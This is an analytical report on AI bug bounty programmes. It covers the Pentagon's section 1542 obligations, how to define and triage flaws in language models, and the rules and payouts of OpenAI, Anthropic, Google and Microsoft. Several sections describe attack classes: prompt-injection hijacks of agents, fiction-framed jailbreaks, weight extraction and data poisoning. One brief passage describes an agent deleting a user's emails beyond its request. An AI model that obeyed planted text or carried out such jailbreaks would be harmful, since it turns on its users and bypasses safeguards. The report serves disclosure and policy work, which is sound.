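No CDAO announcement or news report describes a programme that the office created to comply with section 1542. The office's news list has no items between 5 June and 9 July 2024, a period that includes the 19 June deadline. The 5 June item is about working with the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, and the 9 July item is about a data platform.

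This is fairly good evidence that the office has not run an open bounty on the models it uses, because an open bounty has to advertise for researchers. It is much weaker evidence about whether the office met its legal duty, which was only to develop a programme. The office could have written a plan it never carried out, or run a bounty for a few invited researchers without publicity. Budget papers, hearing transcripts and audit reports could also mention a plan that never received a press release, but the search behind this finding did not cover them.

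The news coverage also doesn't show whether the CDAO briefed Congress by the December 2024 deadline, and a spoken briefing may not have left a public record. If the office did brief the committees, it could have presented both the continuous bounty and the bias bounty.

The office could also argue that the exercises it had already run were the programme. They compare as follows.

| | Continuous bounty | Bias bounty | Medicine pilot |
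|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | December 2023 | January 2024 | January 2025 |
| Target | DDS websites | An open-source language model | Three unnamed language models |
| Was the department integrating the model? | No model tested | No sign of it | It was considering two uses |
| Who could take part? | Invited researchers at first | The public | Military health staff |
| Did it pay for findings? | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |

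The bias bounty is the strongest candidate for the programme Congress ordered. It paid outsiders to find flaws in a foundation model, and it finished almost four months before the deadline. The CDAO planned it before the act became law, but that doesn't disqualify it, because Congress did not require the office to start from scratch. Its focus on bias instead of security holes doesn't disqualify it either, because Congress left "bug" undefined.

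The choice of model is a bigger problem, because the law covers models that the department is integrating into its work. The bias bounty tested a publicly available model on imaginary military tasks, and there is no sign that the department was adopting that model. The findings might suggest what to look for in other models, but they would not show whether the department's own systems had the same faults. The bounty also lasted a month and covered one type of flaw, and its only announced successor, the second exercise, seems never to have happened.

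The medicine pilot came closer to real use, because the department was considering language models for those two jobs. But these were still "prospective use cases", according to the release, and the pilot lacked the payments that define a bounty. The two exercises could reasonably serve as groundwork for a section 1542 programme. Calling them the programme itself would stretch the wording of the law, and the CDAO does not appear to have publicly claimed that they are.

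### The models arrived and the bounty team left

When Congress passed the act, the Pentagon was mostly still exploring what generative AI might do. A task force had collected more than 180 possible uses by November 2023. On 9 December 2025, the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to its staff. The War Department (2025) announced Google's Gemini for Government as the first model on the platform and said that AI had reached every desktop in the Pentagon and in American military installations around the world.

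Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the Pentagon intended its generative AI platform for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The department added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. Claude was also due to join, but its developer, Anthropic, wanted contract terms that barred the military from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which a federal judge ruled illegal in August 2026.

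In May 2026 Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said it had about 1.5 million AI users, up from roughly 80,000 a year earlier (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*). His figure covers all AI users in the department, some of whom may not use GenAI.mil.

The department is clearly integrating these models into its operations, so they fit section 1542 much better than the chatbot in the bias bounty. They also have weaknesses that the bias bounty was not designed to find. According to the department's announcement, Gemini can carry out agentic workflows and check its answers against Google Search. Both features make prompt injection a concern.

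All three products are cleared for Impact Level 5, which allows them to handle sensitive but unclassified information. The clearance covers the security of the cloud service that stores and processes the data, not how a model will respond to a prompt injection or a jailbreak, or whether it will treat two candidates for promotion fairly.

In March 2026 the department asked companies for software that could run evaluations, including adversarial ones, and for benchmarks covering unclassified, secret and top secret work. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* describes the project, called Mystic Depot, which the department is running with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It would let the government retest each new model on the same tasks. The request was for tools for the government's own testing and did not offer outsiders a reward for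 finding flaws.

Meanwhile the department lost most of the people who knew how to run bounties. DDS had joined the CDAO in 2022, when the department formed that office by merging four technology groups. In April 2025 nearly all of DDS's staff resigned. WLS-AM's *Pentagon's Defense Digital Service team resigns en masse* (2025), summarising a report by Politico, said that the 14-person team had come under pressure from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk. DDS's director, Jennifer Hay, who had helped to launch the continuous bounty, planned to leave by 1 May.

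TechRadar's *The entire Pentagon defense technology team is resigning* reported that the CDAO would take over many of the team's duties. But later in 2025, current and former officials told DefenseScoop that the CDAO had also been losing senior leaders and technical staff for months while its future remained uncertain. The office survived, and Cameron Stanley headed it in March 2026.

A new team could build on the playbook and the experience of buying from the platforms, which the department still has, but it is unclear who that team would be. In August 2026, more than a year after the resignations, CDAO's *Hack the Pentagon* page still listed DDS as the team that runs the department's bounties and gave a DDS email address for offices that wanted one.

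## What counts as a bug in a foundation model?

Congress left "bug" undefined in section 1542, and the judges of the 2024 bias bounty were still revising their criteria while reports came in. Software security has a fairly settled definition of a bug as a weakness that someone can exploit to read data, change it or stop a service from working. Google's general bounty rules list faulty login checks and flaws that let outsiders run code on its servers among the common examples. Longpre and colleagues define a "flaw" in an AI system much more broadly, as any conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a policy, written or implied, on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Such a flaw does not need an attacker and may not have hurt anyone yet. Most disputes about AI bounties concern flaws that fit only this broader definition.

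### The kinds of flaw

Ordinary flaws in the software around a model are the easiest to judge. They harm other users or the company that runs the service. If a chat service lets one customer open another's conversations, a researcher can set up two accounts, read one account's conversations from the other and report the steps. The company can confirm the flaw by repeating those steps, without considering how the model behaves.

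Prompt injection harms the user whose assistant follows planted instructions. A researcher can test for it with their own accounts and a harmless instruction, then show what the assistant did and how often. A sent email or changed calendar is better evidence than the assistant's own description of its actions, which may be wrong.

Data leakage harms whoever owns the leaked information. Models generate convincing fake names and phone numbers, so the researcher has to show that the leaked data is real, for example by storing a made-up phrase in one test account and finding it in another. It also matters whether the owner meant to keep the information secret. Anthropic publishes the system instructions for its models and does not consider it a flaw if Claude reveals them. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of outputs that expose proprietary information about its models' reasoning.

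An agent can harm its user or other people even when nobody attacks it. If a user asks it to tidy a mailbox, it might delete emails it should have filed. A log of its actions, with the state of the mailbox before and after, proves what happened, but the user and the developer may still disagree about whether the request allowed the deletions.

Some attacks combine several of these flaws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, used ordinary software flaws together with a hijack of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the attack worked about half the time and, under certain conditions, let an attacker remotely control the agent's session and impersonate the user. If a programme sent the software flaws to one team and the hijack to another, both teams might underestimate the severity of what they were sent.

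In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, and any victims are people the user later harms. A triager can easily confirm that the model answered a question it should have refused, but only a specialist can confirm that the answer is correct and would help someone do harm, because a jailbroken model may give instructions that don't work. The evidence can also be illegal, since possessing or submitting child sexual abuse material can be a crime even when a model made the images. Longpre and colleagues found that few of the 12 reporting systems they studied warned researchers about this.

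A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Extracting them harms the developer, who loses valuable property, and possibly the public, because a thief can run the model without the developer's safety classifiers. Only the developer can compare the extracted numbers with the originals, so a researcher who reports an extraction has to rely on the developer to confirm it honestly.

Extracting training data harms the people whose details it contains. Researchers rarely have the training data, so they have to argue from the output that the model reproduced it. A long passage that matches an obscure document word for word is strong evidence, whereas a common phrase proves nothing.

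Poisoned training data is material planted to make a model misbehave. It can harm everyone who uses the model, or any other model built from it. It is probably the hardest flaw for an outsider to prove, because the behaviour may look like an ordinary mistake. A researcher can more easily show that outsiders could alter a dataset than that the alteration changed the model.

False or biased output harms the people who rely on it and the people it describes. One wrong answer shows little, since every model makes mistakes. A good report needs a reliable source for the right answer and a pattern of errors, such as regularly getting the dose of a certain drug wrong. A bias report needs a controlled comparison of the kind Keith moved towards in the 2024 bounty, repeated until chance is an unlikely explanation.

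### Validity, duplicates and severity

curl's developers could run one command and see the error. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and its developer may change the model or its classifiers between the report and the check. If a triager repeats an input and gets a refusal, the report may be false, the flaw may appear only sometimes, or an unrelated update may have removed it. A triager therefore has to ask how often the flaw appears, and the answer affects its severity too. It also complicates the usual practice of paying only the first person to report a flaw. One researcher may report a weakness with an input that works one time in twenty, and another may follow a week later with an input that nearly always works.

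Triagers also need to know what the model should have done, and developers seldom write this down in enough detail to settle a dispute. Anthropic wrote a detailed standard for hacking-related requests to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. It intends its classifiers to block prohibited and high-risk requests and allow benign ones. Low-risk requests, which could help attackers but mostly help defenders, fall in between. Anthropic expects to allow many of these and block many others, because it deliberately made the classifiers cautious. A researcher who gets an answer to a low-risk request therefore can't tell whether a safeguard failed, and a refusal of a harmless request may be a side effect of this caution that Anthropic has accepted. Most researchers have much less guidance than this. Without a written standard, the triager reads the report and then decides what the model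 should have done, and a company that would rather not pay can call the behaviour intended.

Duplicate reports are hard to identify because many different inputs can exploit the same weakness. Kurosawa's flaw in curl is listed as CVE-2024-8096 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of software flaws. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a similar catalogue for machine learning models in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), but deciding what a single entry would cover is hard. Suppose one pupil gets finished answers from the school's homework helper by asking for a scene with a teacher, and another gets them by asking for a poem about an exam. The requests share no wording, but they may exploit the same weakness, which is that the helper stops following its rule when it writes fiction. The school has no faulty line of code to compare. It could check whether one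 repair stops both requests, but only after making the repair, and that repair might block one wording without fixing the cause.

A programme that treats every new wording as a new flaw will pay repeatedly for paraphrases. But if it treats all tricks that use fiction as one flaw, then once someone reports a weak version, it won't pay anyone who later finds a powerful one.

Severity depends on where people use the model. A model that confuses two drugs with similar names does little harm in a crossword app but could kill someone in a hospital, and the developer who receives the report may not know that a hospital uses the model. Severity also depends on what people could do without the model. Google (2023) excluded reports of harmful answers if the information was already available online. OpenAI likewise excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language or information that is easy to find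 with a search engine.

Anthropic uses the same comparison in a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Reviewers score how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of task the technique works on, how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and how easily attackers could find it. The scores add up to a provisional level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If the attacker gains nothing, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores. Anthropic's example is a hypothetical jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used logging software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would rate 0 today because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

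Fable 5 had already shown what can happen without an agreed scale. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how researchers at Amazon and other companies reportedly jailbroke the model within days of its release. Anthropic called the flaw "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the administration stressed that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access, which it later restored. CNAS proposes a scale much like Anthropic's, but adds a separate score for whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an agent's extended task.

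### A worked example: OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI's safety bounty, which opened in March 2026, accepts reports of planted text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, but only if the hijack is "reproducible at least 50% of the time". OpenAI's announcement did not specify how many attempts a researcher or triager should make, though that number can greatly affect whether a hijack passes the test.

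Suppose an attack has a true success rate of 40%, which is too low to pass the test. A triager tries it ten times and accepts the report if it works at least five times. If the attempts are independent, the probability of exactly *k* successes in *n* attempts is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where *p* is the true success rate and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. With *n* = 10 and *p* = 0.4, adding the probabilities for five to ten successes gives the attack about a 37% chance of passing. With a hundred attempts and a pass mark of fifty, the chance falls to about 3%.

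The same formula gives the chance of passing for other attacks:

| True success rate | Passes a 10-attempt test | Passes a 100-attempt test |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |

A short test is also unfair to researchers with good findings. An attack that works 60% of the time is above the threshold, but it fails the ten-attempt test about one time in six. More attempts hardly help with an attack that works exactly half the time, because random variation will put its measured success rate just above or below the threshold.

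The researcher may also run the test more than once and submit only the best result. With three batches of ten attempts, the attack that works 40% of the time has about a 75% chance of passing at least once. A programme should therefore require researchers to report every attempt, or have its own staff run the deciding test.

The rules should set the number of attempts and the pass mark in advance. They should name the product, model version and settings, and require a fresh session for each attempt, since an agent that remembers the last attempt may behave differently on the next. They should define success by what the agent does. If the planted text tells the agent to forward an email, the attempt succeeds only if the email leaves the account, and saying that it will send the email is not enough. The tester should also vary the user's request, because the score greatly overstates the danger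 of an attack that works only when the user types one particular sentence.

If the agent takes five minutes per attempt, a test of a hundred attempts lasts more than eight hours. A sensible compromise would be to run ten attempts first and continue to a hundred only when the result is near the threshold.

The 50% threshold limits how much time triagers spend on unreliable reports, but it is a poor measure of danger. If 10,000 agents read a page containing an attack that works 5% of the time, the attack will hijack about 500 of them. A programme could reasonably accept a lower rate for attacks that steal money or private data than for those that cause a nuisance.

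### What AI vendors accept

Few AI vendors had addressed these questions when Piao, Li and Woods examined the policies of 264 companies for *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). They chose the companies from nine lists of AI products kept by Gartner, a market research firm, and left out those that merely put a chatbot on their website. They searched bounty platforms, standard security contact files and the companies' own sites, and found 168 policies. They extracted 422 passages about AI from the policies that mentioned AI flaws. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 of these passages and agreed closely.

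The vendors divide as follows.

| Approach to AI flaws | Vendors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cover them in the main programme, though often with exclusions | 38 | 14% |
| Send them to a separate channel that does not pay | 8 | 3% |
| Accept security reports but do not mention AI flaws | 115 | 44% |
| Reject them explicitly | 7 | 3% |
| Have no reporting channel that the researchers could find | 96 | 36% |

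The paper also says that 48 vendors mention AI flaws, while the relevant rows here add up to 53, but the difference is too small to affect the overall pattern. A bigger uncertainty is how to interpret the 115 silent vendors. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, even though its policy did not mention AI flaws. Silent vendors may well accept a report if it shows familiar damage such as stolen data.

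The policies that do mention AI flaws follow a similar pattern:

| Kind of flaw | Vendors that include it | Vendors that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Extraction of the model | 9 | 1 |
| Poisoned training data | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False output | 1 | 6 |

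These numbers are small, and the jailbreak figure depends on only 11 companies, but the pattern makes sense. Vendors accept reports of flaws that threaten their customers' data or their own property, which their security teams already know how to judge. They are much less willing to accept reports of flaws in what the model writes, because people can dispute both the intended behaviour and the harm.

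Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents that Piao and colleagues matched to these vendors, yet only 5% of the vendors accepted reports of such problems. The comparison probably exaggerates the mismatch, because the incident database relies heavily on news stories, and companies can fix security flaws before journalists hear of them.

The study covers policies up to August 2025, so it is out of date for some of the largest companies. Piao and colleagues list OpenAI among the vendors with a separate, unpaid channel, but seven months later OpenAI began offering rewards for reports of agent hijacks.

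### The argument over jailbreaks

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives two practical reasons for excluding jailbreaks. They typically affect only the user's own session, so their impact is hard to assess. They are also hard to tell apart, which makes it difficult to reward only the first person to report each one. Google has also argued that it may not be feasible to stop them completely. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google's later AI programme still excludes jailbreaks, but the company encourages people to report them by other routes.

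Other vendors gave similar reasons for excluding AI flaws in general. According to Piao and colleagues, eight said in effect that such reports show no real security impact, seven said that the model was behaving as expected, and five cited the difficulty of reproducing the flaws. Before it opened its safety bounty, OpenAI argued that model safety issues were not separate vulnerabilities it could fix directly.

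The study takes its title from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which describe abuse risks as "often inherent to product features" to explain why the remedy is usually to add protection rather than remove the feature. Google was not justifying a refusal to accept reports, since the same rules cover those risks under a paid programme. A flaw can therefore earn a reward even if it cannot be removed entirely.

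In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute Google's claim that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work. They argue that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both have an interest in better reporting channels, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself. They also tried the feedback buttons in Google's products. These let a user flag a bad answer but not describe the method that produced it, which the developer would need to know. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have also said that bounties for bypassing safeguards could be useful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

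Google's point about the user's own session is convincing when a chatbot swears at the person who tricked it, but weak when the model gives working instructions for a weapon, because the user can then hurt other people. Duplicate reports are a harder problem. If Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that one repair can block a whole class of jailbreaks, a programme could count all the jailbreaks the repair blocks as the same flaw, but it would have to hold back some rewards until the repair was ready.

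Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that developers grade reports themselves, often against criteria they keep private. A developer that advertises its model's safety has a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor, and one company may put a finding in its top category that another considers unimportant. They want developers to publish criteria detailed enough for an outside specialist to apply, and to let an independent expert hear appeals. They also want published statistics to include any decision by a developer's leaders to overrule the expert.

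## What do AI companies' programmes cover and pay?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft pay outsiders for finding flaws in their AI products, but none advertises a jailbreak reward that anyone can claim. Their open programmes mostly pay for flaws that let an attacker harm another user or break into the company's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer tens of thousands of dollars for jailbreaks that produce dangerous biological information, but only to approved applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement.

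The main programmes stood as follows in late 2026. Google's rewards are those it announced when it opened its AI programme in October 2025.

| Programme and target | Accepts | Excludes | Who may enter | Top reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty: ChatGPT, Codex and other products | Ordinary software vulnerabilities | Model safety issues | The public | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | Responsible disclosure |
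| OpenAI safety bounty: agents and other products | Agent hijacks and harmful actions, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks | The public | $7,500 (reported) | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI biology bounty: GPT-5.6 onwards | Universal jailbreaks that pass a set biology test | All other flaws | Approved applicants | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic model safety bounty: the classifiers on its most advanced model | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | Narrow jailbreaks, software vulnerabilities | Approved applicants | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement, which still applies after a fix |
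| Google AI programme: Search, Gemini, Workspace and others | Unwanted changes to a victim's account or data, data theft, phishing, model theft | Jailbreaks | The public | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Reasonable notice before publication |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty: the consumer version | Software vulnerabilities, manipulated answers and leaks that affect customers | Prompt injections that affect only the attacker, bad content, leaked system instructions | The public | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion | Coordinated disclosure |

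### OpenAI's security bounty

OpenAI opened its security bounty in 2023 with a top reward of $20,000. It announced changes to its bounties in *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) and raised the maximum to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. Only exceptional findings could earn that much, and serious flaws often earned far less. Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that let an attacker read private chats, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*.

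On 2 November 2026 OpenAI raised its rewards for medium, high and critical flaws. The midpoints of those reward ranges more than quadrupled on average, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). A critical flaw in ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex or the interface other companies use to access OpenAI's models can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. OpenAI kept the $100,000 maximum for exceptional flaws but added bonuses on top of it.

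The bonuses reward a high-quality report, long service in the programme and a finding in a recently launched feature. They multiply one another. In the example that Punto Informatico gives, a researcher in the top loyalty tier reports an exceptional flaw in a new feature. The new feature multiplies the base by 1.30 and the good report by 1.15. If *L* is the loyalty multiplier, then:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × *L* = $171,925

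This makes *L* equal to 1.15. Only OpenAI's most loyal researchers can therefore earn the widely reported maximum of $172,000, and only for an exceptional flaw in a new feature. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI presented the sum as an illustration and had not paid it to anyone.

Clubic also describes an attack that takes over a ChatGPT account with one click. Reporting it would have earned $6,500 under the old rates and could earn $51,577 under the new ones. A base of $30,000 with all three bonuses gives the same sum, so most of the increase comes from the higher base. A researcher with no loyalty bonus who sends a good report about an older feature would get $34,500, more than five times the old reward.

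OpenAI applied the new rates to reports still awaiting payment and promised to make up the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days.

### OpenAI's safety bounty

OpenAI's safety bounty, which opened to the public in March 2026, pays for reports of some harms that do not involve a conventional security vulnerability. Reports of agent hijacks have to meet the 50% rule. OpenAI also accepts reports of an agent doing something forbidden on OpenAI's website at scale, such as opening thousands of accounts. For other harmful actions by an agent, the researcher has to show "plausible and material harm". Another category covers ways around OpenAI's account controls, such as letting a banned user return or making an automated program look like a person.

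OpenAI set further conditions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. The flaw must be in a current product, and there must be clear steps that would fix or reduce it. Researchers may attack only test accounts they own. If their test involves another company's tools, they must also obey that company's terms of service.

OpenAI did not mention sums in its announcement, but Quinn, a reporter for the technology site Digit, gives a maximum of $7,500 for flaws in its agents. The November increase was for the security bounty. Because of the gap between the two programmes, a researcher's pay can depend heavily on how a flaw works, even when the victim suffers the same harm. If a line of planted text makes an agent send a user's private files to a stranger, the report belongs in the safety bounty, with its reported cap of $7,500. If the stranger could open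 the same files because OpenAI's software failed to check permissions, the report would belong in the security bounty, where a critical flaw can earn $30,000 before bonuses. OpenAI's safety and security teams both review submissions to the safety bounty and may move a report from one programme to the other.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty but has run private bounties for jailbreaks that produce dangerous biological information. These have covered ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

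OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreaking prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of OpenAI's questions on biological and chemical safety. The prompt had to work from a clean chat without triggering OpenAI's moderation. The first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts would win $10,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success.

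OpenAI cut the test to five questions for GPT-5.5 but kept the $25,000 first prize. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) refers only to biology and does not list the $10,000 prize. With fewer questions, a jailbreak that works most of the time is much more likely to pass. Assuming independent answers, a prompt that gets a good enough answer to each question 80% of the time would clear ten questions in a single run about 11% of the time (0.8^10) and five about 33% (0.8^5). However, the new questions may have been harder, and OpenAI had probably strengthened its safeguards in the meantime.

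On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into an "ongoing private program" and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The $50,000 reward applied to both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 until testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July. The programme covers OpenAI's most advanced models from GPT-5.6 onwards. OpenAI promised to tell researchers in the programme, not the public, about later changes in scope.

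Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must already have a ChatGPT account. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also invited biology testers from a vetted list. The non-disclosure agreement for that bounty covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so participants could not publish even a failed attempt without permission.

### Anthropic's universal-jailbreak bounty

Anthropic has raised its maximum reward for universal jailbreaks twice. In 2024, it offered up to $15,000 for attacks in high-risk areas such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In 2025, it offered up to $25,000 for attacks involving broadly the same weapons topics (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). Since March 2026, the maximum has been $35,000, and the programme now focuses mainly on biological threats (*Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, 2026).

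The 2024 and 2025 bounties tested safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released and could still change. The current programme is permanent and tests the safeguards on models already in use. Participants attack Anthropic's safety classifiers, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic sometimes adds a short trial of classifiers it hopes to launch.

Accepted applicants receive an invitation through HackerOne and a private set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic also gives them free access, for authorised testing only, to a copy of its most advanced model with the same classifiers as the public version, so they do not have to pay for thousands of queries. Anthropic updates this copy whenever it deploys a newer model or new classifiers.

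A universal jailbreak earns a reward only if it produces highly specific harmful information. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, using a private rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers are, and decides at its sole discretion what counts as a substantial amount of harmful information. A researcher whose jailbreak gets good answers to half the questions therefore cannot work out the reward in advance. Anthropic offers its maximum for each new universal jailbreak, whereas OpenAI's rules for GPT-5.5 reserved the main prize for the first jailbreak to answer every question.

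Participants may say that the programme exists and that they are in it. They may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. They also may not discuss the questions, the classifiers, the models they tested or the other participants. Anthropic may use and publish the data participants submit for as long as it likes.

Anthropic handles ordinary software vulnerabilities through a separate security bounty on HackerOne, which covers its systems and user data. Under its published policy, Anthropic pays nothing for a report that lacks enough detail to reproduce the issue.

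### Google and Microsoft

Google began paying for reports of flaws in generative AI in October 2023, under its existing bounty programme for product abuse. Two years later it moved these rewards to a separate programme. Two of its security engineering managers admitted that the scope of the AI rewards had not always been clear, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

The new programme sets rewards by product and type of harm. SecurityWeek lists three product tiers. The flagship tier covers AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications. The standard tier includes AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and the lesser Workspace applications. Most other AI features are in the third tier.

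Google can pay $20,000 for a report of an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as a calendar invitation with planted text that makes Gemini delete the recipient's files. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* puts the reward for stealing sensitive data at $15,000 and the maximum for helping phishing attacks or stealing a model at $5,000. The maximum for model theft is surprisingly low, since a stolen model could be worth far more to a competitor or a foreign government. Google apparently bases its rewards mainly on harm to users rather than the value of its own property.

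Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer version of its AI assistant in web browsers, in Windows, on phones, and on WhatsApp and Telegram. Microsoft publishes a price for each type of flaw at each level of severity:

| Type of flaw | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection (running the attacker's code) | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Improper access control | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
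| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Inferential information disclosure | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

The last two types are specific to AI. Inference manipulation means interfering with a model's answers, as a prompt injection does. Inferential information disclosure means working out hidden information from the answers, such as what was in the training data. Microsoft pays as much for either as for a badly configured website, and about a quarter of what it pays for code injection. When a report fits several types, Microsoft pays the highest award. A researcher whose prompt injection steals private data could therefore earn more by proving the theft, which might count as ordinary information disclosure, than by showing only that the model obeyed the injected text.

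These sums are for complete reports, and an incomplete report earns a tenth as much. In a bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version built into Outlook, Word and Teams, Microsoft offered $10,000 for even a low-quality report of a critical code injection, compared with $3,000 for an incomplete report about the consumer version. The workplace bounty ran only from 17 February to 18 March 2026, and only participants in a live hacking event could claim rewards.

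Microsoft has made few changes for newer models. In September 2025 it removed the "model manipulation" category from the consumer bounty's price list to match its severity scale, and its 2026 revisions added no new type of AI flaw. It tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI.

### Why jailbreaks are handled separately

OpenAI has justified keeping jailbreaks out of its open programmes mostly on the grounds that they are hard to fix. It said that it could not fix model safety issues directly and, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, argued in 2023 that investigating them would take a lot of specialist research. Its 2026 safety bounty covers more, but OpenAI still told researchers that it was paying for bug fixes and could not reward "requests for general product improvements".

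Microsoft similarly does not normally pay for types of vulnerability for which it is already seeking a broad remedy. This makes sense for the company, because the hundredth example of a known weakness may add nothing to its plans. Brundage and colleagues suggested nearly the opposite, that AI developers might pay for information about flaws with no ready remedy.

A company can pay bounties for individual agent hijacks even though nobody has a reliable way to stop models from obeying planted text. If a researcher shows that a web page can make an agent send an email, for example, the developer can block that attack by requiring the agent to ask the user before it sends anything.

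OpenAI pays up to $50,000 for a biology jailbreak but a reported maximum of $7,500 for an agent hijack, a gap that the difficulty of repair does not explain. The companies evidently consider some jailbreaks important enough to pay for. A fixed set of questions also avoids many of the disputes that jailbreaks would cause in an open bounty. The company has already decided that the model should refuse every question, so nobody can call the answers intended behaviour. Specialists can prepare a marking scheme in advance, and a jailbreak that gets answers to every question is clearly more serious than one that gets a single rude reply. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI reduced the problem of duplicates by giving the main prize only to the first winner.

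This method needs experts to write the questions and mark the answers, and so far OpenAI and Anthropic have mainly used it for biological and chemical threats. It would be much harder to write a short test for something like bad medical advice, where the right answer depends on the patient.

The companies explain their secrecy rules less fully. Anthropic says its non-disclosure agreement is meant to protect the programme's confidentiality, but doesn't say why the programme should be confidential. It does warn that jailbreaks could do more harm as models become more capable. Its draft severity scale for hacking jailbreaks gives a better idea of its thinking. For ease of discovery, a technique gets the full score if it is already public, and zero if it takes months of specialist work to find or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. By this measure, publishing a jailbreak raises its severity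 even if the model hasn't changed.

The test itself is probably another reason, because correct answers to its biology questions could be hazardous. If the questions leaked, researchers could also prepare jailbreaks that worked on those questions and few others, and the company might mistake them for universal ones.

Google lets researchers publish the flaws it pays for if they give it reasonable notice, and it does not try to control what they disclose. It summed up this policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". The policy does not cover jailbreaks, because Google does not pay bounties for them. In 2024 it planned to give researchers grants to study jailbreaks and work out how to judge their impact and identify duplicates. Google, too, would have chosen who took part. It would have paid for the research whether or not it produced a successful attack, so it would not have had to price each jailbreak.

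Anthropic may have made an exception for jailbreaks that help with hacking. After restoring public access to Claude Fable 5, it opened a HackerOne programme where security researchers can submit such jailbreaks for review. Mitchell (2026) reported on the new safeguards on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. Anthropic's announcement did not mention a reward, an approval process or a non-disclosure agreement. The programme is an open bounty for dangerous jailbreaks if it pays and anyone can join, but a vulnerability disclosure programme if it does not pay.

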